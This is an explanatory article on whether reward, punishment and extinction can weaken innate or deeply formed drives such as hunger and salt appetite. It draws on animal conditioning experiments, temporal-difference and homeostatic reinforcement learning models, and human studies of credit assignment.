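# Whether reward and punishment can weaken innate or deeply formed human drives

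## What it means for learning to weaken a drive

A drive is a motive that makes some states or outcomes good or bad for an organism. Hunger makes food good, fear makes a predator's approach bad, and attachment makes a caregiver's return good for an infant. Humans and other animals develop some drives without training and form others later in life. Reward, punishment and the withdrawal of reward change how they act on their drives. It is harder to establish whether such learning also changes the drives themselves, because an observer sees only behaviour and has to infer the drives from it.

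A person who fasts for two days stops eating but usually still feels hungry. In *Effect of 48 h Fasting on Autonomic Function, Brain Activity, Cognition*, a study of amateur weight lifters, average hunger ratings rose from 42.8 before a 48-hour fast to 77.2 after it, and fullness ratings fell from 40.6 to 1.7. Women in *Comparison of acute intermittent fasting interventions on mood, hunger, sleep quality* also became hungrier, both when they ate only within set hours and when they fasted on alternate days. Longer fasts may differ. According to the review *The ups and downs of caloric restriction and fasting*, people often report that hunger fades as a fast goes on, which would fit a change in ghrelin, a hormone that increases hunger, and leptin, one that makes people feel full. Even then, a temporary drop in hunger would not show that the person had learned not to want food.

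### Behaviour, learned value and drive

Learning could weaken any of three things in the person who fasts, and they need separate names.

An observer can count outward behaviour, such as meals eaten, levers pressed or minutes of crying. This behaviour comes from a policy, which is the learner's tendency to take each action in each situation. A religious rule or a doctor's order can change a hungry person's policy within a day.

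Learned value is the reward that a learner has come to expect from a situation or an action. If a person's usual bakery sold only stale bread for a month, they would expect less when they saw the shop and would probably stop going in, but they would still like fresh bread as much as ever.

The drive itself would have weakened only if fresh bread had become less rewarding to a hungry person. Food when hungry is a primary reward, an outcome that is rewarding or punishing without prior learning. In this technical sense, pain is also a primary reward, with a negative sign. The reward function is the rule that determines how rewarding each outcome is, and in animals its basic terms are largely innate. Weakening a drive means changing one of those terms.

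The same drop in behaviour can have different causes. In *Bidirectional Modulation of Substantia Nigra Activity by Motivational State*, mice had learned to hurry to a food cup when a cue signalled a pellet. They went less often and more slowly once the pellets stopped coming, and also when the researchers had fed them beforehand. In the first case the mice had presumably come to expect less from the cue, and in the second they were simply not hungry, so counting visits to the cup is not enough to identify the cause.

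Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal is acting on an outcome's current value or from habit. *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding* describes an experiment in which mice could drink sugar solution for an hour, then had ten minutes with the levers that used to deliver it, with no sugar available. A mouse that presses less than usual is acting on what the sugar is worth to it now, while one that presses as before is acting from habit, regardless of that value. The test is imperfect, as the paper acknowledges, because a full mouse may press less for reasons that aren't specific to the sugar. Fullness also isn't evidence of a weakened drive, since hunger returns in a few hours.

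### What "innate" means

Here, "innate" means developing reliably without having to be learned from reward or punishment. Hunger fits this definition, and *Are gastrointestinal signals the principal guides to human appetite and energy balance?* treats it as an inborn signal that motivates people to seek food. The definition is narrower than the word's usual sense, but biologists and philosophers have never agreed on a wider one, as the history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) shows.

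Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who founded ethology, the Darwinian study of animal behaviour, at first distinguished sharply between innate and learned behaviour. They defined innate behaviour as constant in form, typical of the species, and able to develop in animals raised alone and without practice. Their favoured test was the deprivation experiment. A researcher raises a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species, and if it sings the normal song the following spring, the song counts as innate. The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that this shows only that the bird did not need the particular experience it missed. It still had food, warmth and the sound of its own voice. Tinbergen came to agree, and by 1963 he thought the label "innate" was "heuristically harmful". Lorenz adopted a different definition, under which a trait is innate insofar as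 inherited information explains its fit to the environment. Ostriches, for instance, hatch with calluses where their legs will later press on the ground.

Reward can help shape a behaviour that researchers have labelled innate. Cowbirds hatch in the nests of other species and never hear their parents sing, so researchers assumed that their song was innate. Meredith West and Andrew King then found that female cowbirds respond to the songs they prefer with wing strokes, and that these displays strongly reinforce the males' singing.

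Other definitions of innateness also have counterexamples, several of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects. If innate means universal in the species, then the belief that water quenches thirst is innate, though everyone learns it. If it means insensitive to the environment, then a male rat's ability to copulate is not innate, because it depends on how much his mother licked him as a pup. Matteo Mameli and Patrick Bateson counted twenty-six proposed definitions in the scientific literature. They judged eight of them independent and potentially useful, but doubted that the eight properties occur together. Heritability can't replace these definitions, because it measures how far differences between individuals are associated with genetic differences. In a population of clones, the heritability of every trait is zero, but that would not make the clones' hunger learned.

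The working sense of "innate" avoids most of this trouble because it excludes only one influence, learning from reward or punishment. An innate drive may still need warmth, a mother's licking or a normal diet to develop. Even so, it is hard to prove that a drive develops without such learning, because reward can be at work where nobody has thought to look, as it was with the cowbirds. Calling a drive innate also doesn't settle whether later learning can change it. In 1919 Knight Dunlap, an early critic of instinct psychology, complained about a writer who had posited a "pugnacious instinct" and inferred that war would always be necessary. But William James had held in 1890 that most instincts exist to give rise to habits and then fade away.

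A deeply formed drive is a strong, lasting motive that develops early in life and is either acquired or of disputed origin. Sexual attraction is the clearest example. Drug craving starts later in life, but it is relevant here because it can also be strong and lasting.

### The procedures

Reward and punishment act on two sorts of response. A Pavlovian response is a reaction to a stimulus, or to what the stimulus predicts, that occurs whether or not it brings a reward. A dog that hears a metronome before each feeding comes to salivate at the sound, although the saliva does nothing to bring the food. An instrumental action, which many researchers call an operant, is learned from its consequences, as when a rat learns to press a lever that delivers pellets. Withdrawing a reward means something different in each case. *Behavioral and Neurobiological Mechanisms of Extinction in Pavlovian and Instrumental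 Learning* (Todd, Vurbic and Bouton, 2013) describes Pavlovian extinction as repeatedly presenting the signal without its reinforcer, the food or shock that used to follow it, and instrumental extinction as letting the animal repeat the action without its reinforcer.

Five procedures recur in experiments and in clinics:

- Reward for a rival behaviour makes something else pay better than the old response. A father praises his daughter whenever she keeps her hands busy with a toy, and she sucks her thumb less.
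- Punishment is an unpleasant consequence that follows an action and makes it less frequent. A cat that gets a squirt of water whenever it jumps on the table jumps up less often.
- Extinction is the decline of a learned response when the outcome that supported it stops coming. Office workers give up on a vending machine that no longer delivers.
- Habituation is the decline of an innate response when its trigger recurs without consequence. A family that moves in beside a railway startles at the first trains and hardly notices the fiftieth.
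- Counterconditioning pairs a stimulus with an outcome of the opposite value. A dog that fears the vet gets a piece of meat each time the vet comes into the room.

These procedures differ in what they leave unchanged. Extinction removes the reward, so the learner can find out that the action no longer produces it. Punishment typically leaves the reward in place. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* explains that an animal shocked for pressing a lever learns a second fact about the lever, while the food or drug still follows the press. The animal has reason to keep its old expectation of reward because that expectation is still correct. Rewarding a rival behaviour may also leave the old expectation intact, since the old response can still produce its usual reward. Unlike the other procedures, habituation acts on an unlearned response.

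Extinction is also slow to eliminate a learned desire in people. The review *Learned Overeating* describes laboratory studies in which a cue that had been followed by food no longer was. Participants' desire to eat in response to the cue declined, but it often stayed higher than their desire in response to a cue that had never been paired with food. In one experiment, this difference remained even after the researchers told participants that no food would follow.

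### How researchers tell suppression from erasure

A response can decline because the learning behind it is lost, which is called erasure, or because new learning inhibits it, which is called suppression. The two look identical at the end of training. Researchers tell them apart by changing the conditions afterwards and checking whether the response returns.

The oldest demonstration comes from a lecture by the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, printed in *Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927). He used a dog that had learned to salivate to a metronome. He sounded the metronome for 30 seconds at a time, at two-minute intervals, gave no food, and counted the drops of saliva. By the last of these trials, the dog took 13 seconds to start salivating and produced 3 drops. Twenty-three minutes later, without having paired the metronome with food again, Pavlov sounded it once more, and the dog started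 salivating after 5 seconds and produced 6 drops.

Spontaneous recovery is the return of an extinguished response after time alone has passed. Pavlov argued from it that extinction cannot permanently destroy the reflex. He also rejected the idea that the salivary gland was merely tired, because it keeps secreting at full strength as long as food follows the signal. He observed that further unrewarded trials deepen extinction even after salivation has stopped, so a response of zero is a poor measure of what the animal has learned. Later work confirmed the effect of time in other species and with other responses. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* cites an experiment in which separate groups of rats waited between 0 and 14 days after a learned fear was extinguished. The rats that waited longer showed more fear.

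Renewal is the return of a response in a place other than the one where extinction happened. Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, studied it in 32 hungry rats, using two sets of chambers that differed in smell and floor. One set also had striped walls. Each rat spent five daily sessions in one chamber, where pressing a lever earned food pellets at irregular intervals of about 30 seconds. Half the rats then had four sessions without pellets in the same chamber, and the other half had them in the other chamber. On the final day, every rat had ten minutes with the lever in each chamber, still without pellets.

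The rats that had gone through extinction in the second chamber pressed more than ten times as much when they were returned to the first. The first chamber's association with food could explain that increase, but it would not explain why the other group, which had both earned and lost its pellets there, pressed 67.2% more in the second chamber, where pressing had never produced anything. All 32 rats pressed more outside the chamber where they had gone through extinction than inside it. In a follow-up experiment, Bouton and his colleagues gave some rats twelve sessions of extinction instead of four. Those rats pressed less overall, but changing chambers still increased their pressing.

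The rats' return to pressing shows that the original learning survived extinction. Nothing that happened between the last extinction session and the test could have taught them that pressing produces food, and no pellet arrived during the test itself. If they had lost the learning, they would have been like rats that had never learned, and a change of floor and smell would have given them no reason to start pressing. Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, compares an extinguished signal to an ambiguous word. People react differently to "Fire!" in a cinema and at a shooting range, and an animal likewise has two meanings for the signal and uses its surroundings to choose between them. The extinction meaning seems to depend more on the place where the animal learned it.

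Two experiments in Bouton's review suggest how persistent the effect is. In one, rats had eight trials of fear conditioning and then 84 of extinction. The fear disappeared after about 20 extinction trials, but even after all 84 it came back when the rats returned to the original place. In the other, rats that had pressed a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine went through 20 sessions without the drug in a different place. When they returned to the first place, they pressed at about the same rate as at the start of extinction.

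Reinstatement is the return of a response after a fresh encounter with the original outcome. A rat learns that a tone precedes a shock, hears the tone alone until it no longer reacts (extinction), and then gets a few shocks without the tone. When the tone sounds again, often a day later, the rat is afraid of it. Bouton found that the shocks must occur in the place where the rat is tested, so general apprehension about the place plays a part. But this apprehension is much less likely to increase fear of a tone that has not gone through extinction, which suggests that it specifically revives extinguished fear. Fear also returns this way after counterconditioning. Rats that had learned to connect a tone first with shock and then with food became afraid of the tone again after new shocks.

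Renewed deprivation is a different test because it raises the drive again. A rat that stops working for food after a large meal and starts again the next morning has lost neither its learning nor its hunger. But deprivation can also act as a context for learning, much as a place does, and behaviour and drive can then move in opposite directions. Schepers and Bouton (2017) examined this possibility in *Hunger as a Context*, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Feeling Sated Can Become a Cue to Eat More* describes the design. Rats learned over 12 days to press a lever for tasty food while they were full. Over the next four days, while they were hungry, pressing no longer produced food. In the test they pressed far more when full than when hungry, so anyone using lever presses to measure hunger would have judged them hungrier when they were full.

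The return of an extinguished response proves that the original learning survived, but the lack of a return does not prove that the learning is gone, because the researcher may have tested in the wrong place or after too short a delay. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, mice explored an unfamiliar arena two hours before an extinction session that began with a reminder of the feared tone. They later showed no spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement. The researchers interpreted this as persistence of the extinction memory, which is a weaker claim than erasure of the fear memory. Specialists mostly accept that ordinary extinction leaves the original learning largely intact, and the review *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for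 learning about both signals and actions. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* adds that some data point to erasure in particular cases.

All of this concerns learned value. The return tests provide little evidence about the drive, because most extinction experiments are designed to leave it unchanged. Bouton and his colleagues kept their rats at 80% of their starting weight so that the animals would want the pellets. To show that a drive had weakened, a researcher would have to test the primary reward. A deprived animal would have to take less of the reward when given free access to it, or work less hard for it in a new task, and the change would have to last over time and in different places.

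Pavlov's laboratory once reported that extinguishing a learned reflex also reduced an unlearned response. A fixed amount of acid in a dog's mouth had produced an average of 6 cubic centimetres of saliva. After the experimenter extinguished a learned reflex based on the acid several times, the same amount of acid produced 3.8. The result comes from one dog, with no later measurement to show whether the drop lasted, and a dog that salivates less at acid may still find it just as unpleasant.

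## How reinforcement learning models represent a drive

The terms "policy", "learned value" and "reward function" come from reinforcement learning, a family of mathematical models of how a person, an animal or a computer program learns from rewards. With these models, researchers can specify exactly which quantities an outcome can change. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the models back to experiments on surprise. The psychologist Leon Kamin found that once rats had fully learned that one cue predicted an outcome, they learned nothing new when he added a second cue. The second cue came just as close in time to the outcome, so closeness in time could not be enough for learning. The outcome also had to differ from what the rat predicted. The Rescorla-Wagner model expressed this idea as a formula in the 1970s, and in the 1980s Richard Sutton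 and Andrew Barto extended it from separate trials to events that unfold over time.

### The temporal-difference update

Sutton and Barto's method, temporal-difference learning, computes a prediction error each time the learner moves from one situation to the next:

prediction error = reward + (discount × value of the next situation) − value of the current situation

In symbols, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). The reward, r, is the score that the reward function gives to what has just happened. V(s) is the learned value of the situation the learner is leaving, and V(s′) is the learned value of the one it is entering. The discount, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. A positive error means that the learner had undervalued the situation it just left. It corrects the old value by a fraction of the error, and this fraction is the learning rate, α:

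V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The policy changes as well, because the learner comes to favour actions that lead to higher values.

Suppose a hungry rat hears a tone, sees a light and then eats a pellet with a reward of 10. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and both cues start with a value of zero. On the first trial, the pellet produces an error of 10, which raises the light's value to 5. On the second trial, the step from tone to light produces an error of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, which raises the tone's value to 2.25 before the pellet arrives. After many trials, the light's value is close to 10 and the tone's is close to 9, and the pellet produces almost no error because the rat expects it.

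In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported a similar pattern in monkeys' midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded fired more when a reward, or a cue for one, came unexpectedly. The same neurons did not react to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward did not come. When later researchers used light to stimulate dopamine neurons in rats, the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored, as the rats in Kamin's experiment did. This is evidence that the dopamine signal causes learning.

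Dudhabhate and Costa describe the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors as one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they also note exceptions. Many dopamine neurons do not show this resemblance, and it is clearest in those that run from the ventral tegmental area of the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. Even there, a 2013 study found that dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the original theory does not predict. Some researchers interpret the rise as a sign of value or motivation, while others have adjusted the model to explain it.

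On the prediction-error account, dopamine corresponds to δ in the equation, not r. A drop in dopamine when a pellet fails to arrive therefore suggests that the rat will expect less next time, not that it now finds pellets less rewarding.

In extinction, the pellets stop. The first missing pellet produces an error of 0 − 10 = −10, and the light's value drops from 10 to 5. On the next trial, the step from tone to light produces an error of 0.9 × 5 − 9 = −4.5, and the tone's value drops from 9 to 6.75. Eventually both values approach zero and the rat stops going to the food cup. The pellet's score stays at 10 because the update uses it as an input but doesn't change it. Punishment also leaves this score unchanged in the model. If a lever delivers a pellet worth 10 and a shock worth −15, the value of pressing moves towards −5, but the pellet still contributes 10.

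The basic model overwrites the old value during extinction, so it wrongly predicts that the value is erased. The rats in Bouton's renewal experiments started pressing again when the chamber changed. A model that treats the two chambers as different situations can avoid this error, because extinction in one then leaves the value learned in the other unchanged.

The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, argues that no amount of value learning can modify the reward function, because the reward function is the standard for judging whether that learning succeeds. He considers an agent that gets more reward from cheese than from grapes. It might choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will choose cheese. Giving the agent a higher-order reward function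 to revise the first does not solve the problem, because the higher-order function is then fixed.

Sripada allows more flexibility in what people find rewarding. He suggests that a boy who enjoys watching athletic displays and spending time with his father and friends may become attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, and then find the team's success rewarding in itself. The basis on which such attachments form is fixed. On this view, a motive can be a source of reward without being inborn, and people could acquire some deeply formed drives this way.

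His argument follows from how the models define learning, so it cannot establish what happens in animals. Hormones, illness, injury or ageing might change a reward function without any value learning, and a severe punishment might do so through the stress it causes.

### From Hull's drives to homeostatic reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learning models take the reward function as given. As Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, the model's designer decides what counts as reward. But a theory of animal drives has to explain why the same food pellet is more rewarding to a hungry rat than to a full one.

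In 1943, the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a need, which he defined as a departure of the body from its best condition, produces a drive. Whatever reduces the drive is rewarding. Drive reduction theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but critics found facts that it could not explain. Animals prepare for needs that have not yet arisen. People work for money, which reduces no bodily need by itself. Food delivered directly into a vein is not rewarding, although it relieves the physical cause of hunger just as well as food taken by mouth does.

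Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined Hull's idea with the temporal-difference update. They represent the body's state, H, as a point with one coordinate for each quantity that the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature. The set point, H*, is the ideal state. Drive is a measure of the distance between them:

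D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

If n and m are both 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance, and other choices make drive grow faster or slower as the body moves away from the set point. The reward for an outcome that shifts the body's state by K is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The reward for a pellet depends on how hungry the animal is, but the rule for calculating that reward stays the same. With suitable values of n and m, the model also captures competition between drives. Severe hunger lowers the reward for outcomes that don't relieve it, which fits the observation that hungry animals show less sexual behaviour.

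Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises this reward, and discounts the future, also minimises its discounted deviation from the set point. Each reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next. The discounted sum of these rewards is the initial drive minus (1 − γ) times the total discounted drive that follows, where γ is the discount factor. The agent can't change its initial drive, so it can collect more reward only by having less drive along the way. Without discounting, γ equals 1 and the second term disappears, so a path on which the animal nearly starved would yield as much reward as a direct path to the same end state.

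The combined theory can resolve critics' objections to Hull's theory. Money and food signals acquire value through the ordinary update because they precede outcomes that reduce drive. The update can also explain preparation for future needs, as Keramati and Gutkin illustrate with an older experiment. Researchers gave rats a cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the cue came without alcohol and the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had been warming up in advance. In the model, an agent learns this response because it reduces the later deviation from its set point.

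Keramati and Gutkin suggest that food delivered into a vein is unrewarding because animals estimate the fall in drive from taste and other sensations in the mouth, before digestion has had any effect. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals could peck a key for water. Those that received the water by mouth pecked more at first and then stopped as their thirst declined, but those that received the same amount directly into the stomach never took up pecking. The use of taste to estimate drive also explains why animals seek saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories.

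### A worked example: eating under a penalty

A one-dimensional example shows how punishment can stop a behaviour while leaving the drive intact. The body's set point is 10, drive is the squared distance from it, and a meal raises the body's state by 2. The reward for a meal is the drop in drive. At state 6, a meal reduces drive from (10 − 6)² = 16 to (10 − 8)² = 4, so the reward is 12. At state 9, a meal takes the body from 1 below the set point to 1 above it, so drive is unchanged and the reward is 0.

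Now add a penalty of 15 for eating:

| State before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward from the meal | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −15 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 12 | −3 |
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 64 | 36 | 28 | 13 |

At state 6 the penalty outweighs the reward of a meal, so the agent doesn't eat and the punishment appears to work. But as the agent goes without food, its state falls and a meal becomes more rewarding. Below 5.25 the reward exceeds the penalty, and the agent eats again. At state 2 the penalty would have to exceed 28 to prevent this. The penalty changed the agent's choice at state 6, but a meal there still reduces drive by 12, as it did before the penalty.

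The example depends on the body using up food over time. Keramati and Gutkin's original model has no such process, so an agent that reached its set point once could stay there without eating again. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) corrected this by letting the internal state change continuously, even when the agent does nothing.

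A weakened drive would appear in the model as a lower set point. If the set point fell from 10 to 7, a meal at state 6 would earn a reward of 0, and the agent would have no reason to eat there even without a penalty. To distinguish this agent from one that is avoiding punishment, an experimenter could remove the penalty, make sure the agent had learned that it was gone, and offer the meal again at state 6. Only the agent with the original set point would eat.

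Set points may move, although Keramati and Gutkin kept theirs fixed for simplicity. They suggest that a set point that adapts to experience could help explain drug tolerance, addiction and obesity. They also show that very tasty food can have the same effect as a higher set point. If a dessert adds 2 to the state, as the meal does, but also carries a bonus of 4 for its taste, the agent responds to the dessert as if the set point were 11. At state 9, an ordinary meal earns a reward of 0, while the dessert earns 4.

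### When rats suddenly want salt

The table shows the reward for eating at state 2, but the agent also needs a way to estimate it. An agent that has never been that hungry has no past reward to go by. Researchers can use salt to test what animals do in this position, because laboratory rats get so much sodium in their food that they have almost never been short of it.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid into the cage. One lever, accompanied by its own sound, signalled that a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, would flow into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. The rats reacted to it with disgust. Another lever signalled sugar solution, and the third signalled nothing. The solutions arrived whether or not the rats pressed a lever. After at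 least 50 pairings of each signal with its solution, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the effects of sodium deficiency and cause a strong appetite for salt by the next day. In the test, they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change and they continued to ignore the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers.

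When the rats tasted the concentrated salt again later that day, they showed facial signs of pleasure 40 times as often as on any earlier day. Overnight they drank 20.67 millilitres of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.67 in their normal state. Five days after the main test, with their sodium restored, they were again much less attracted to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the concentrated solution in the meantime.

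A model that stores only past values can't predict this. Every experience with the salt lever had been unpleasant, so its stored value was negative. The rats neither saw the lever nor tasted the salt between the last training session and the test, so no prediction error could have raised that value. The model predicts that a sodium-deficient rat would keep avoiding the lever until it tasted the salt and found it pleasant, and would then change its behaviour gradually. Treating sodium deficiency as a new situation doesn't help, because the lever would start with no value in that situation and the rat would have no reason to approach it.

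The rats must have remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste and evaluated that taste according to their current need. Robinson and Berridge describe this with a model in which the body's state directly adjusts the learned value of a cue. Homeostatic reinforcement learning can explain the result if the agent predicts the outcome and then calculates how much it would reduce drive, as in a version Keramati and Gutkin describe. They argue that their theory explains preparation better than models like Robinson and Berridge's. In the alcohol experiment, the rats warmed up while their temperature was still normal, so no current need could have increased the cue's value.

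The salt experiment shows that dozens of unpleasant experiences can produce strong avoidance without weakening the drive that would reverse it. But the study was small, and it tested a Pavlovian response, approaching a cue, which some models of choice treat separately from instrumental action. In other experiments, rats newly short of sodium had to taste salt again before they would perform actions that had previously produced it. Robinson and Berridge think a distinctive cue for salt explains the different results, and they cite an older study in which sodium-deficient rats pressed more on a lever they associated with salt.

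The role of dopamine in salt appetite is also unclear. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found that the salt lever and sodium deficiency together strongly activated the nucleus accumbens and other dopamine-related regions. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons responded differently to salt depending on an animal's sodium balance. But in the same study, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change salt appetite. That part of the dopamine system may therefore respond to the need for salt without being necessary for the motivation to get it.

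### Motives without a set point

The homeostatic theory suits hunger, thirst and salt appetite because physiologists can measure the quantities involved. It is harder to apply to curiosity and the desire for approval. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory applies only to rewards with a corresponding regulatory system and name social rewards and novelty as a key challenge.

Yoshida and his colleagues, one of whom helped create the theory, are more optimistic in their review. They describe a proposal that people set financial goals that act like set points, and a 2025 study of brain circuits that appear to regulate animals' social contact much as others regulate food intake. For curiosity, they point to a machine learning method that gives the agent extra reward for visiting unexplored situations or making prediction errors. They regard this as a complement to homeostatic reward,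 so they do not derive curiosity from a set point.

Extending the theory in this way could make it circular. Keramati and Gutkin based reward on physiology to avoid saying both that animals seek reward and that reward is whatever animals seek. A researcher can measure blood glucose without watching what an animal chooses, but if the only evidence for a person's financial set point is how hard they work for money, the theory is circular again. The study of social circuits is more promising in this respect because its aim is to find a signal that researchers could measure independently of the behaviour they want to explain.

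People also seem able to create new rewards. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* argues that human rewards include outcomes that are valuable only because of a person's current goal. Someone solving a crossword may be pleased to find a seven-letter word, although the word satisfies no bodily need and has never come with food or money. If such outcomes are part of the reward function, people can change part of it within minutes. But the evidence concerns temporary goals, and it gives no reason to think a hungry person could decide not to find food rewarding.

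### Whether people are reinforcement learners

Reinforcement learning models usually fit human choices well, but other processes can produce similar choices. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reanalysed seven datasets from 594 participants. In the main task, people used right-or-wrong feedback to learn which of three responses was correct for each of two to six items. They could hold the answers for a few items in working memory, which stores information briefly, but with six items they had to rely more on slower learning.

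People's mistakes are the most informative part of the data. Each item had two wrong responses, and a learner that follows prediction errors should avoid whichever one it has tried more often. Participants did so when there were few items. In four of the five datasets that included sets of six items, they no longer avoided their earlier mistakes in those sets. In two datasets, their later mistakes were more likely to be ones they had already made repeatedly.

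The best-fitting model combined working memory with a habit process that strengthened whatever response a person had just made, right or wrong. Neither process is reinforcement learning in the standard sense. The habit process alone could never learn the correct answers, but the combination can, because working memory guides people towards correct responses often enough for those responses to become habits. The same kind of model also fit best in a version of the task with unreliable feedback, although only 34 people took part.

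Other recent work also gives memory a larger role. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* examined a task in which people chose repeatedly among four options for points. The latest reward entirely replaced the old value of the option a person had just chosen, as if the person had remembered that reward. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) questions the common assumption that a few gradually updated quantities both summarise past rewards and determine choices.

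Other evidence, however, suggests that humans are reinforcement learners. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* discusses studies in which people learned to favour features of a choice, such as its position, that they knew had nothing to do with the reward. This is hard to explain by deliberate memory, but an automatic process that assigns value to whatever came before a reward would produce it. Sripada's argument about responsibility would apply to humans only if they are reinforcement learners, which Sripada calls an open empirical question.

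The tasks in this debate use points or the word "correct" as rewards, so they test how people learn from outcomes and provide little evidence about what makes food or safety rewarding. But if Collins is right about habits, a person may keep repeating an action after its reward has gone, partly because they have done it so often. The repetition would not by itself be evidence of a strong drive.

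## How a learner decides which action to blame or credit

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier action, thought or cue an outcome should strengthen or weaken. It is difficult because many harmless events can come between a cause and its effect, and because several possible causes may be present at once. For example, a wedding guest who is ill the next morning might blame the oysters, the champagne or a nephew who coughed through dinner. If the illness came from the nephew, a guest who blames the oysters will stop eating them but keep sitting next to him.

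### Blame over time

The basic temporal-difference update is slow to reach distant causes. In the earlier example of a rat that heard a tone, saw a light and ate a pellet, only the light gained value on the first trial. Many reinforcement learning models speed this up with an eligibility trace, a number for each action or situation that fades with time and sets its share of the next update. For actions, the procedure is:

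1. Taking an action sets its trace to 1.
2. At each later step, the trace falls to a fixed fraction of its previous size. Here the fraction is 0.8.
3. When an outcome produces a prediction error, the value of every recent action changes by learning rate × prediction error × trace.

Suppose a learner takes six actions, A to F, and receives a punishment of −10 right after F, although A caused it. All values start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.5.

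| Action | Steps before the last action | Trace | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 1.00 | −5.00 |
| E | 1 | 0.80 | −4.00 |
| D | 2 | 0.64 | −3.20 |
| C | 3 | 0.51 | −2.56 |
| B | 4 | 0.41 | −2.05 |
| A (true cause) | 5 | 0.33 | −1.64 |

The last action, F, gets the full update even though it was harmless. The true cause, A, gets 0.33 of that update, or about 9% of the total blame. One punishment therefore discourages F about three times as strongly as A.

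Further experience can correct this. If the learner takes F again and nothing bad follows, the error is 0 − (−5) = 5, and F's value recovers from −5 to −2.5. But the learner has to try F again, which F's lower value discourages, and F has to occur sometimes without A. If the six actions form a fixed routine, F's value will stay at least as low as A's. A slower decay would give A a larger share of the blame, but also the harmless actions in between. With no decay, all six actions would share the blame equally.

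Traces also can't separate causes that occur together, since their traces are identical. A learner can sometimes use past learning to tell them apart. Kamin's rats, for example, learned nothing about a second cue when the first already predicted the outcome. Without such experience, a learner needs another way to choose between the causes.

### The "Planets and Pirates" game

People often keep doing things that have bad consequences for them. They may want the reward too much, mind the consequences too little, or not know which of their actions has those consequences. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested these three explanations in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*.

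The participants were 135 psychology students who played an online game. Each student could click on two planets, and every click had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. After six minutes, the researchers added pirates. A click on one planet now also had a 20% chance of bringing up a spaceship a second and a half later. The ship stayed on the screen for six seconds and then took a fifth of the student's points. Clicks on the other planet were just as likely to bring up a different, harmless ship. Both planets still earned points at the same rate as before, so students could do well by avoiding the pirate planet. About half the times a ship appeared, they could also spend 50 points on a shield that blocked any attack.

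After nine minutes with the pirates, 43 students strongly preferred the safe planet. The other 92 still divided their clicks about equally. These 92 clicked as much overall as the 43, but on average they made no significant gain in points while the pirates were active.

The students rated each part of the game after every round. The two groups disliked the attacks equally. The 92 who kept losing points liked the rewards slightly less than the others did, so a stronger liking for rewards can't explain their losses. Both groups knew which ship attacked, but the 92 were much worse at identifying which planet brought that ship. They used the shield about as often as the others but didn't reliably save it for the pirates.

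The students' beliefs about the game were consistent with each other even when one of those beliefs was wrong. The researchers multiplied each student's estimate of how often a planet brought a ship by the student's estimate of how often that ship attacked. The result was close to the student's direct estimate of how often clicking on the planet led to an attack.

Students' beliefs about which planet caused the attacks correctly identified their group in 84.7% of cases, compared with 68% if every student were classified as insensitive to punishment. Questionnaires on impulsivity, anxiety and personality did not distinguish the groups. However, students reported their beliefs after each round, so they may partly have been making sense of what they had just done.

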